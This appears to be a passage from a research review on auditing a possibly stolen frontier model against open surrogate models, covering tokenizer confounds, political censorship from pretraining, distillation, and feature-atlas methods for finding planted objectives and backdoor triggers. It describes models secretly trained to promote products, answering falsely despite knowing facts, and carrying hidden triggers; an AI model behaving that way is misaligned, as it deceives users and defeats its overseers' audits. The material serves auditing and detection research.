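Even a token that both models have can mean different things in each. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a language of two letters, A and B, and a tokenizer with the tokens "A", "B" and "AA". The tokenizer always merges two As at the start of a text into "AA", so if the first token is "A", the next letter can't be another A. A model trained on such tokens therefore gives A a probability of zero at that point, even if A follows A 70% of the time in the language itself. The token "A" means "an A with no A after it" in this model, but just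 the letter in a model with no "AA" token.

### Comparing the strings that both models share

The simplest remedy is to compare only strings that are a single token in every model. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, used this method to study whether a model's response to meaningless input reveals its model family. The experiment gave each model the same token twice and recorded the most likely next token. It compared the results as text because the same token number can stand for different text in different models.

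Of 4,090 candidate strings, mostly frequent words and keyboard characters, 3,471 were single tokens in all of the first 12 models, most of which had similar tokenizers. When Vera Zúñiga added a model with a vocabulary of 30,000 mainly non-Latin tokens, the number of shared strings fell by about 96%, to 152. An auditor who added such a model to a reference panel would lose most of the strings used for the comparison.

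Vera Zúñiga suggests either finding the shared strings separately for each pair of models or comparing the models at the level of bytes, but tried neither. The first method could let an auditor compare the target with each surrogate on thousands of strings, but each comparison would cover a different set. A difference of 10% from one surrogate and 20% from another would then not show that the first surrogate is closer to the target.

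The study also suggests that tokenizers explain only part of the resemblance between models. Among 19 models with seven groups of tokenizers, belonging to the same family predicted agreement better than having the same tokenizer. However, models in the same family usually have the same tokenizer, and Vera Zúñiga could not rule out an effect of the tokenizer.

### Converting tokens to bytes

Computers store text as bytes, using one byte for a plain English letter and two to four for many other characters. Nearly all models can represent the same text as the same bytes, so their byte probabilities can be compared even when their token probabilities can't.

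To find the probability that a text starts with a string x, Phan and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that could begin it:

p(x) = Σ p(t), over every token sequence t that covers x.

A sequence covers x if its text begins with x and its last token reaches or passes the end of x. The probability that byte b comes next is then

p(b | x) = p(xb) / p(x).

In the Berlin Wall example, two of model A's tokens begin with "198", so the probability of "198" is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. The probability of "9" after "198" is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Model B gives 0.80 and 0.75 directly, so the false difference disappears.

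Phan and colleagues used this conversion to average the predictions of models with different vocabularies. The combined models scored up to 3.7% higher than individual ones on tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding, so the converted predictions were good enough to combine. An auditor could subtract the converted probabilities instead of averaging them.

The exact calculation can be slow because a long string has many possible token sequences. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) kept only the most probable sequences and got accurate results at reasonable speed on four open models. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) describes a shortcut that needs no extra runs of the model. It is exact for the first byte of each token but approximate for later bytes. In one example, it drops every continuation of the token "is",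 which has a probability of 12.5%, and keeps only the longer tokens "isu" and "isk".

Vieira and colleagues also show that ending a prompt with a space can sharply change a model's predictions, which could easily affect an audit. Given the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.98 to "one", the next word in the proverb. If the prompt ends with a space, that probability falls to 0.0000005. The tokenizer normally attaches the space to the start of the following word, so the model has rarely seen a separate space before a word. Two models with different tokenizers may react differently to the same stray space, and an auditor could mistake this for a difference in knowledge.

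Bytes are too small to replace tokens in Diff Mining. Learning that the target favours the letter "c" is of little use when the word of interest is "chocolate". Comparing the probabilities of whole words or replies is more informative. The exact probability of a word or reply is the sum of the probabilities of every token sequence that spells it, as *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) sets out. Most auditors would probably use only the tokenizer's standard sequence, since it usually has most of the probability.

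Auditors should not average these scores per token. Suppose both models give a 40-byte reply a log-probability of −12, but the first splits it into 8 tokens and the second into 10. The averages per token are −1.5 and −1.2, so the reply seems more likely under the second model, even though both models average −0.3 per byte.

### How much does the tokenizer change behaviour?

To measure a tokenizer's own effect, researchers need models that differ only in their tokenizers. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 such models, each with a tokenizer from an existing system such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 or Qwen 3. All had about a billion weights and the same architecture, and each trained on 100 billion tokens from the same sources of text. Any token that appeared in several vocabularies started training with the same values in each model that used it.

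The researchers began with easy questions, such as naming the capital of France, that most of the models answered correctly. Native speakers then altered the questions in ways that real users might, for instance by adding typing errors or leaving out accents. The test covers English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. For each kind of change, the researchers calculated

relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after the change) / original accuracy.

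A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a relative drop of 25%.

| Change to the question | Average drop | Smallest drop (tokenizer) | Largest drop (tokenizer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styled Unicode characters, English | 53% | 11% (XGLM) | 61% (Comma and mBERT) |
| Optional accents and marks, other languages | 44% | 33% (TokenMonster) | 55% (Llama 3.2) |
| Foreign keyboard or Latin spelling, other languages | 31% | 23% (TokenMonster) | 36% (Qwen 3) |
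| Scientific diagrams and notation | 28% | 10% (TokenMonster) | 43% (Tekken) |
| Formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language | 22% | 14% (mBERT) | 29% (XGLM) |
| Typing errors and other noise, other languages | 21% | 18% (three tokenizers) | 25% (Gemma 2 and Aya) |
| Typing errors and other noise, English | 15% | 10% (TokenMonster) | 19% (Aya) |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes, English | 11% | 4% (ByT5) | 18% (Tekken) |

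The average drop across all the changes ranged from 17% to 27%. The models with the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 tokenizers both lost 26% on average, but when the accents changed, the model with Llama's tokenizer lost 55% and the one with Qwen's lost 42%. On LaTeX, they lost 17% and 26%, respectively. An auditor comparing real Llama and Qwen models could find gaps of this size and wrongly attribute them to post-training.

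The 14 models also differed in how much text they were trained on. Some tokenizers fit more text into each token, so 100 billion tokens came to about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 for Gemma 2. When Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text, the models' accuracy on the original questions changed, but the difference in text did not explain how well they handled the altered ones.

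The problem may persist in larger models. With one tokenizer, the average drop was 26% for models with 300 million and one billion weights, and 22% for a model with seven billion. Much larger commercial-scale models did only modestly better. Converting tokens to bytes during testing also gave limited improvement, presumably because it corrects the measurement without changing what the model has learned.

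Researchers have warned against using released models to compare tokenizers. Qwen 3 and Llama 3 also differ in training data, length of training and architecture, so if one performs better, its tokenizer might not be the reason. For an auditor looking for the effects of post-training, the tokenizer is one of the confounding differences, because a gap between the stolen model and its substitute baseline might come from the tokenizer instead of post-training.

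A surrogate with the target's tokenizer avoids most of these difficulties, and developers often reuse each other's tokenizers. Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer, and the Pythia models use GPT-NeoX-20B's. A shared tokenizer is therefore weak evidence that two models have a common origin.

### Which differences to suspect first

If the tokenizers differ, an auditor should be most suspicious of differences between the models on misspelled words, numbers, code, less common scripts or unusual characters. A typing error can make a tokenizer split a familiar word into pieces that the model has seldom seen together. In Turkish, moving one space in "gün sayısı" ("number of days") makes Llama 3.2's tokenizer produce "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". ByT5 reads single bytes, so it gets the same bytes in a slightly different order.

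Tokenizers also split numbers differently. GPT-4's splits "1337" into "133" and "7", while others split every number into single digits. If the target does arithmetic worse than the surrogate, this difference is a possible cause.

There is less evidence on code, which TokSuite left out because models of that size gave inconsistent results. But tokenizers treat repeated spaces differently, and spaces can change what a program does. The tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, can't represent curly brackets, which made T5 models poorly suited to many programming languages. An auditor who suspects that a stolen model writes insecure code should therefore check whether it is just worse at processing the code in the prompt.

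Unusual characters are the easiest to mistake for a backdoor. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" but is a different character, and some characters have no width and are invisible. If the target answers a question normally but fails when one of these is present, it may seem to be reacting to a secret trigger. XGLM's tokenizer converts styled characters to plain ones before they reach the model, which explains its small drop in the table. A surrogate with that tokenizer would make almost any target look unusually sensitive to styled text.

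An auditor can rewrite the prompt in plain characters, with numbers as words, and see whether the difference remains. If it does, the tokenizer is probably not the cause. If it disappears, the auditor still can't rule out a backdoor, because a trigger may depend on the exact characters. The target's behaviour is then a better guide. A poorly tokenized prompt would be expected to cause confusion, such as the wrong answers to easy questions that TokSuite measured. The tokenizer is a much less likely explanation if the target responds to the odd characters with fluent and consistent behaviour, such as adding the same security flaw every time.

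## Could the difference come from pretraining or scale instead of post-training?

The difference could come from pretraining or scale. Researchers have changed a model's political answers by altering only its pretraining text. A stolen frontier model will also have abilities that no open model has, whether or not its developer trained for them. The surrogate's training matters just as much. Its developer may have removed some kinds of data, which makes the target look unusual, or trained it on the target's replies, which makes the target look normal.

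Small base models refused almost half of a set of harmful requests before any post-training, so a difference in refusals could come from pretraining. Political censorship is a better test case because researchers have studied it in training text, base models and finished assistants.

### Political slant from pretraining text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, changed what a model read before post-training and kept the post-training the same. They started with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen relatively little Chinese, and gave copies of it extra pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

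- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on the same topics and from the same dates
- a random sample of web pages that excluded the other two sets

Each copy then went through standard post-training in English. The researchers asked the finished models in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, and compared their answers with those of the model that had no extra pretraining. A model with extra pretraining on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. If the articles had no effect, the figure would presumably be around 50%.

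The other two sets shifted the answers in the same direction, but by less. The original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on unscripted state news answered that the country is a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no, citing the "people's democracy".

An auditor who found that last model and compared it with an ordinary Llama 2 assistant would see a clear slant toward the Chinese government. The post-training data was ordinary English, so the slant belongs to B − S, the gap between the true base and the surrogate. The auditor could easily mistake it for the result of somebody training the assistant to defend the government.

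The experiment exaggerates the effect in one respect. The scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, whereas a commercial developer would mix them with an enormous amount of other text. Waight and colleagues call their design an imperfect approximation, which they used because training many large models from scratch would cost too much.

Real training data does contain a lot of this material, though. Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, to state-coordinated news. That is 1.64% of the Chinese documents, and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, between 3% and 24% matched. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text. When the researchers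 gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, which suggests that they were trained on the originals.

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) found a similar effect in systems that had no post-training. It compared two sets of word embeddings, which give each word a vector based on the words that appear around it. One set was trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, and the other on Chinese Wikipedia. The sets differed politically in ways that reflected censorship, and classifiers built on them labelled some news headlines differently. An auditor should therefore expect political differences between any two base models whose developers collected Chinese text from different sources.

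### Chinese base models and finished assistants

Finished Chinese assistants differ from others by much more than a slight slant. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8%.

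Pan and Xu examined how much of this gap comes from training data. If Chinese text were responsible, the same model should refuse much less in English. The models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which should not happen if the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious in general. Pan and Xu conclude that training data cannot explain the whole gap but may explain part of it.

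Pan and Xu also point to Chinese regulation as a likely cause. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. But the rules also require companies to make sure their training data is lawful, so a company could comply partly by filtering its pretraining text. The Chinese regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources". Pan and Xu's study is observational and compares no base models, so it can't show which stage of training produced the refusals.

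It would help to know whether a model lacks a fact or is withholding it. One of Pan and Xu's Chinese models described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The model may have been trained to evade the question, or it may have made up an answer because its training data contained almost nothing about him.

Some models give false answers even though they know the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used 90 questions on censored topics to study two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The censored models sometimes answered correctly, so they had the facts. When the researchers asked a censored model to judge whether its own replies were true, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. This makes gaps in the pretraining data an unlikely cause of the false answers, which the researchers attribute to training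 that suppresses the facts. Still, a base model can learn a fact from one document and the official denial from another, so knowledge of the fact doesn't prove that the denial came from post-training.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a finished Qwen model with a base model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, first fine-tuned the base so that its activations imitated those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. The training minimised

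average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖hₗ(imitation, x) − hₗ(finished model, x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the layers. The imitation learns the general effects of post-training this way, such as the usual style of an assistant's reply. Any large mismatch that remains on new prompts should then point to subjects that the finished model handles differently from ordinary conversation.

To find those subjects, the researchers measured the mismatch on 518 groups of ten prompts each. They expressed each group's average s(G) as a distance from the average μ of a group of harmless prompts, in units of that group's standard deviation σ:

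z(G) = (s(G) − μ) / σ.

The group about politically sensitive topics in China had the largest mismatch of the 518, with a z above 4. When the researchers repeated the procedure with Llama 2's base and chat versions, the same group's mismatch was below the average for harmless prompts, so imitations don't generally get this subject wrong.

The result for a DeepSeek model was much weaker. The same group had z-scores of only 1.8 and 0.9 on two measures of mismatch, and although it ranked in the top 5%, about 25 groups could have ranked above it. DeepSeek's base model may already have treated these subjects much as the finished model does, or the method may have missed the change.

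For Qwen, this is decent evidence that post-training changed how the model processes political questions about China. But Haselhorst and colleagues describe the comparison in one place as base against instruct, and elsewhere write that the starting model for the censorship tests was only from the same family as the finished one, not its ancestor. If so, differences in pretraining could have contributed to the mismatch. The mismatch also shows only that the two models process the questions differently, not which one is more willing to answer them.

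The researchers also contradict themselves about intent. In one passage of their appendix, they describe the behaviour as deliberately trained in, but in their limitations section they correctly note that comparing base and instruct models cannot separate an intended effect from any other effect of post-training.

If an auditor instead fine-tuned a Llama base to imitate a stolen Qwen model, Chinese politics might again rank first among the 518 groups, but the cause could be the Chinese text in Qwen's pretraining data.

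### Data that the surrogate's developer removed

An ordinary target can look suspicious if the surrogate's developer deliberately left something out of its training. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in December 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%.

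Suppose a stolen model also scores 90.5% on the hacking test, after training that neither added nor removed anything to do with hacking. It would fail half as often as Kimi K3.1 Pro (9.5% of the time instead of 19%), but the two might be equal on general coding, because Moonshot kept that part of the training. An auditor would expect the same pattern if the stolen model's developer had secretly trained it to attack computer systems.

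Comparing the target with a base version of the surrogate would not necessarily show whether the difference comes from post-training. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the removed material had been in both the reinforcement-learning tasks and the mid-training data, the selected text used late in pretraining. The published scores don't show how much of the 9.5-point drop came from removing it from each.

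An auditor could at least learn about this case, because Moonshot announced it. Most data decisions stay private. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases in a report, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that none of them came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires of an open source model. The training data for any of those models could lack a subject that the target's developer left in.

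### Skills that come with scale

Moonshot's scores also show how much ability can change from one release to the next. The previous Kimi model scored 33% on the hacking test, according to The Next Web. The new one scored 48 points higher even with the hacking material removed, a difference about five times as large as the filter's effect. An auditor who used the older model as a surrogate could therefore find a large gap in hacking skill even if nobody had planted anything.

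The best open models are slightly behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, measured on an index that combines many tests. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises an analysis by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who checked how long after a closed model reached a given score an open model with the same score was released.

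| Open model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag grows again after release because closed models keep improving. By December 3, 2026, 93 days had passed since a closed model reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

A few months can be enough to make a skill look new. Mozilla estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models can complete half the time doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the best closed model can handle tasks

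2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.7

times as long as the best open one can. If the target completes ten-hour tasks half the time, the surrogate would have the same success rate on tasks of a little under six hours. On an eight-hour hacking task, the target would succeed more often than not and the surrogate would usually fail. The auditor might conclude that the target had a skill the surrogate lacked, when both were on the same path a few months apart.

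The gap in an audit could be wider than these averages. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions are not available online. An auditor who writes new questions is in effect using a private test. A thief might also take a model before its release, and that model would be ahead of the public models used in these estimates.

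The strongest open model may also be impractical as a surrogate. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 processors. Mozilla describes such models as open but says most people who have them can't run them. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. Anyone equipped to run a stolen frontier model could probably run a large surrogate too, but researchers have tried cross-architecture crosscoders only on much smaller models.

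A target that is slightly better than the surrogate at everything and far better at hacking may not have had special training in hacking, because ordinary models are also uneven. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, notes that Kimi K3 ranked third overall on one general index when it was released. But the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. A stolen American model could show the same gap over Kimi K3 because the surrogate is weak at hacking.

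An auditor can also compare the target with other closed models, even though the auditor can only send them questions. If several commercial models of about the same age can do the task, the target's skill is probably a normal result of scale and recent training. If none can, special training becomes a better explanation.

### Habits that the surrogate inherited

Distillation causes the opposite problem, hiding behaviours that the surrogate learned from the target. Political censorship is again the best-documented case. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censors, and found that the censorship carries over, though imperfectly, to models trained on R1's outputs.

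A surrogate's origin can be misleading. Anthropic cites research in which DeepSeek's R1-70B refused questions about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek made R1-70B by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on R1's answers, so an American model acquired Chinese restrictions. If R1 were the stolen model, an auditor might choose R1-70B as the surrogate because its base is American, and then find little difference between the two on Chinese politics.

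Because the transfer is imperfect, distillation may shrink a difference without removing it. Suppose the target refuses 60% of questions on a subject and an open model would refuse 20% without distillation. If distillation passes on half of the 40-point difference, the open model will refuse 40%, and the auditor will measure a gap of 20 points. The auditor might not investigate a gap that small among the other differences between two unrelated models.

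Some traits can pass from one model to another through unrelated text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of answers, up from about 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points. The researchers also proved that if both models start from the same weights, a single small enough training step on the first model's outputs cannot move the second model away from the first, whatever the outputs are about.

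This suggests that a surrogate's origin affects which traits it can inherit from the target. A rival company's model starts from different weights, so it should mostly pick up what is visible in the target's replies, such as refusals, stock phrases and political positions. It is unlikely to pick up behaviour that never appears in those replies. An open model from the target's own developer might share the target's starting weights, and could then inherit traits that no one would notice by reading the training text.

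Outsiders usually cannot tell how much distillation took place. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation in late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Interconnects argues that distillation from American models contributed little, if anything, to Kimi K3's performance. That may be true, but an auditor cares more about behavior such as refusals, and a small set of copied replies could teach a model when to refuse while doing little for its ability in mathematics.

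A model can also pick up another assistant's habits during pretraining, from web pages that quote that assistant's replies. In one of the steering tests, Qwen3-8B described itself as a model trained by OpenAI, which could have come from either pretraining or post-training.

Timing can rule out some of these routes. A surrogate that finished training before the target existed cannot have copied it, although it may have copied an earlier model from the same developer. Using an older surrogate therefore reduces inherited habits, but older surrogates are also further behind the target in ability, which makes it harder to tell planted skills from the effects of scale.

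### Chance differences between training runs

Two models trained with the same recipe can behave differently because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an older Google language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were trained on the same data with different seeds.

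On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested whether the copies recognised that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on sentences of this kind ranged from 0% to 66%. An auditor with only two of these copies could easily have mistaken such a gap for a deliberate change in training.

All the copies shared the same pretraining, so the experiment covers only the randomness in fine-tuning. Copies pretrained separately would probably differ more. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and larger models may vary less on such a simple question.

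An auditor cannot measure this variation for a stolen frontier model, because that would require the developer's data and at least one more full training run. In the BERT experiment, scores hardly varied on the broad test but varied widely on the narrow one. A single odd result on a narrow test is therefore weak evidence that the target's post-training caused it, while a consistent difference across many related questions is harder to attribute to chance.

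## Can a surrogate reveal a behaviour that was planted on purpose?

A surrogate can help reveal a planted behaviour, but the clearest successes come from experiments where researchers already had prompts that bring the behaviour out. The closest test used a group of four open models as the baseline, and a feature for the planted behaviour ranked first in every run. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to show an auditor identifying a planted behaviour with only an unrelated surrogate and without knowing what to look for.

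### How a reference feature atlas works

When an auditor compares a target with a single surrogate, some of the differences come from the surrogate's own peculiarities. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (July 2026), Wu and Che reduce this problem by using several open models together as the baseline, which they call a reference panel. They chose five finished assistants with seven to nine billion weights each, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. Mistral was the target in one experiment, with the other four as the panel, and Qwen was the target in another.

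The work starts with the panel. The researchers run the same text x through all four models and record each model's activation hᵢ(x) at a layer about 60% of the way through. As in a crosscoder, an encoder E turns the four activations into one list of feature strengths, z(x), and each model has its own decoder Dᵢ:

z(x) = E(h₁(x), h₂(x), h₃(x), h₄(x))

ĥᵢ(x) = Dᵢ z(x).

The list has 65,536 features, and only the strongest are active at any time. Training minimises the sum of the four models' unexplained variance,

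Σᵢ FVU(hᵢ, ĥᵢ), where FVU(h, ĥ) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

and h̄ is the model's average activation. A value of 0 means that the features rebuild the activation perfectly, and 1 means that they do no better than guessing the average every time.

These shared features are the atlas. To add a target, the researchers keep the atlas fixed and fit one new decoder on neutral text, choosing the matrix D(target) that minimises

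FVU(h(target), D(target) z).

The new decoder has to predict the target's activations from what the four panel models compute on the same text, because the encoder never receives the target's activations.

The researchers then subtract this prediction and train a sparse autoencoder on the remainder:

r(x) = h(target, x) − D(target) z(x).

Suppose someone has trained the target to promote a dessert brand. The panel models all have features for desserts and recommendations, so the decoder can account for much of what the target computes when it recommends a dessert. No panel model has a feature for the brand, so the brand-specific part should stay in the remainder. A pairwise crosscoder has to fit both shared and exclusive features into one limited list, whereas using the atlas removes most of the shared concepts before the search for exclusive ones begins.

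An auditor would also save time on later audits, because the atlas needs to be trained and interpreted only once, and each new target needs only its own decoder and a small autoencoder.

### Three planted objectives

Wu and Che fine-tuned copies of both targets, each to pursue one of three objectives that no panel model had. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's ancient theory that the planets move in small circles called epicycles, and to work support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion, into replies.

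For each copy, they fitted the decoder on neutral text and then collected replies to two sets of prompts, one that brought out the objective and one that did not. They trained the autoencoder on the remainders from both sets and ranked its features by how much more active they were on the replies that showed the objective.

A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each target. Suppressing the highest-ranked features while the model wrote its replies stopped the planted behaviour in both targets.

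On Mistral, the researchers also tried a pairwise crosscoder, with Llama as the other model, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained only on the target.

| Method | Baseline | Average rank of the planted feature on Mistral | Training data for each new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference atlas | Four open models | 1 | 52,622 tokens for the decoder and 360 transcripts for the autoencoder |
| Pairwise crosscoder | Llama | 9 (± 5) | 400 million tokens |
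| Single-model autoencoder | None | 12 (± 6) | 400 million tokens |

The crosscoder's result matters most to an auditor with one surrogate. It ranked the planted feature ninth, only three places higher than the autoencoder with no baseline. That gap is well within the variation between runs, so there is little evidence here that a single unrelated surrogate helped. The panel did better, but the other two rankings are still usable because an auditor could easily read the top twenty features.

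The comparison may also favour the atlas, because its autoencoder was trained on a few hundred transcripts, many of which showed the planted objective. The other two methods had the same number of features, 4,096, but were trained on 400 million tokens that presumably covered many other subjects, leaving fewer features to represent a dessert brand. However, the atlas's six highest-ranked features were less selective for the objective. They were typically 8.5 times as active on it as on the control replies, compared with 9.7 times for the single-model autoencoder and 10.7 times for the crosscoder.

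### How well the panel explains a new model

The decoder also measures how unusual the target is by the share of the target's variance that the panel's features cannot explain. For Qwen, this share was 0.53 when it was a member of the panel and 0.73 when it was the held-out target.

Wu and Che also replaced the model's activations with the rebuilt ones, let the remaining layers run, and measured how much the predictions changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

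KL = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) is the original probability of token v and q(v) is its probability after the replacement. For Qwen, it rose from about 0.18 as a panel member to 1.25 as the held-out target. Since exp(1.25) is about 3.5, the replacement typically cut the probability of a token that Qwen would have chosen to less than a third. At 0.18, the same probability falls by only about a sixth.

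Wu and Che argue that the atlas can describe Qwen, because it did much better when Qwen was on the panel. The gap should then show how much of Qwen lies outside what the other four models share. This is reasonable, but the atlas fits any model worse when it wasn't trained on that model. Mistral's unexplained variance rose from 0.35 to 0.59 when it was held out, a slightly larger increase than Qwen's. Only the KL divergence clearly sets Qwen apart, since the held-out Mistral's was 0.43, about the same as OLMo's as a panel member.

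These figures come from ordinary Mistral and Qwen models with nothing planted in them, so a high value is a sign of an unfamiliar model rather than a suspicious one. A stolen frontier model would probably score high against a panel of small open models whether or not its developer had planted anything, because larger models seem to have different features in their middle layers.

The values are also hard to compare between experiments. In an appendix, Wu and Che report an unexplained share of 0.117 for a copy of Mistral with a planted objective, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary model. They give no reason for the difference, and the two figures may use different definitions.

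### A political difference in Qwen

Wu and Che also looked for differences that nobody had planted. They compared 96 replies on political subjects with 96 neutral ones about institutions, and ranked the leftover features of the ordinary Mistral and Qwen models in the same way as before.

In Qwen, the top features concerned emergency restrictions, suspending the media during unrest, claims of election irregularities, and arguments that put law and order ahead of individual rights. To test whether these features affected behaviour, the researchers used two sets of 20 political prompts and sampled 50 replies to each prompt. Every reply to the first set was a refusal to engage, and every reply to the second framed the issue around public order. When the researchers suppressed the features, refusals fell to 64% and public-order framing to 42%. Replies to 100 prompts about subjects such as mathematics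 and recipes were essentially unaffected.

Wu and Che call this finding panel-relative. The other four models were all trained in the West, and if the panel had included a model closer to Qwen, the same features might have appeared in the atlas instead of the remainder. They also could not find political prompts on which Qwen behaved neutrally, so the result applies only to the kind of prompts they tested. They have withheld those prompts, partly to protect collaborators with ties to countries where the subjects are sensitive, and this makes the result harder for others to check.

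The experiment does not show which stage of training produced the framing. All five models are fully trained assistants, and political slant can come from pretraining text alone.

Mistral's remainder also contained political features, including ones for denying protest permits in the name of public order and presenting surveillance as a defence against terrorism. Political features in the remainder are therefore weak evidence that a developer planted something. The suppression test strengthens the case for Qwen, but the researchers did not report the same test on Mistral's political features.

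### What the researchers knew beforehand

The perfect ranking depended on prompts that brought out the planted objective, and an auditor of a stolen model would have to guess the subject before writing such prompts. An auditor who already suspected a hidden advertisement for desserts might not need an atlas. The modified models showed their objective in every reply to the relevant prompts, so reading a few replies would have revealed the brand name. The feature is still useful for studying how the model produces the behaviour and for switching it off.

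An auditor with no specific suspicion would have to start from neutral text. When Wu and Che trained autoencoders on the remainders from ordinary web pages, 2,939 features were active for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen. At one minute per feature, reading them all would take about 49 hours for Mistral and 112 for Qwen. These models had no planted objective, so all of those features were normal background. A feature for a rare behaviour might not be on the list, since an autoencoder cannot learn a feature that is never active in its training text.

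An auditor with the true base can do better than this. Kocher and colleagues used Diff Mining to recover words related to many of the 52 planted biases from ordinary text alone. Nobody appears to have repeated that test with a surrogate.

The planted objectives were also easy to detect for other reasons. They were small, artificial additions about unusual subjects, and the researchers made sure that no panel model shared them. Anything that all the panel models do counts as normal, so a target trained to flatter users will not stand out if all four open assistants flatter them too.

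Another weakness is that Wu and Che used different prompts as controls rather than a different model. Petrowitsch and colleagues show why this matters. For each backdoored model, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger first or second in several backdoored models, but ranked it just as high in the harmless versions. The method had detected text the models learned to recognise in fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. This happened with the true base available, and a surrogate would add further differences.

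### Comparing replies with those of other developers' models

An auditor can also use a panel without looking inside the models. In a framework from June 2026, Arbabi and Kerschbaum compare a target's replies with those of several other chatbots to find behaviour particular to one company, which they call proprietary alignment. They treat the other chatbots only as a sample of how chatbots usually behave, not as neutral or correct.

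The models compared with the target should come from different companies, so that they are unlikely to share a policy, and should differ in architecture and training. All the models must answer the same questions under the same conditions. The auditor also has to choose a subject on which the target might behave differently.

The framework measures the difference in two ways. One uses a separate model to turn each reply into a vector e. For K chatbots, the distance of chatbot j from the others on question q is

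δ(q, j) = [1 / (K − 1)] Σₖ≠ⱼ cosine distance(e(q, j), e(q, k)),

averaged over all the questions. This is the distance on which DeepSeek-R1 stood out for questions about China but not for questions about the United States.

The other measure uses a language model as a judge. The judge scores each reply from 1, for a neutral and factual answer, to 10, for a refusal or outright censorship. The deviation on question q is

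d(q) = s(q, target) − median of s(q, k) over the other chatbots,

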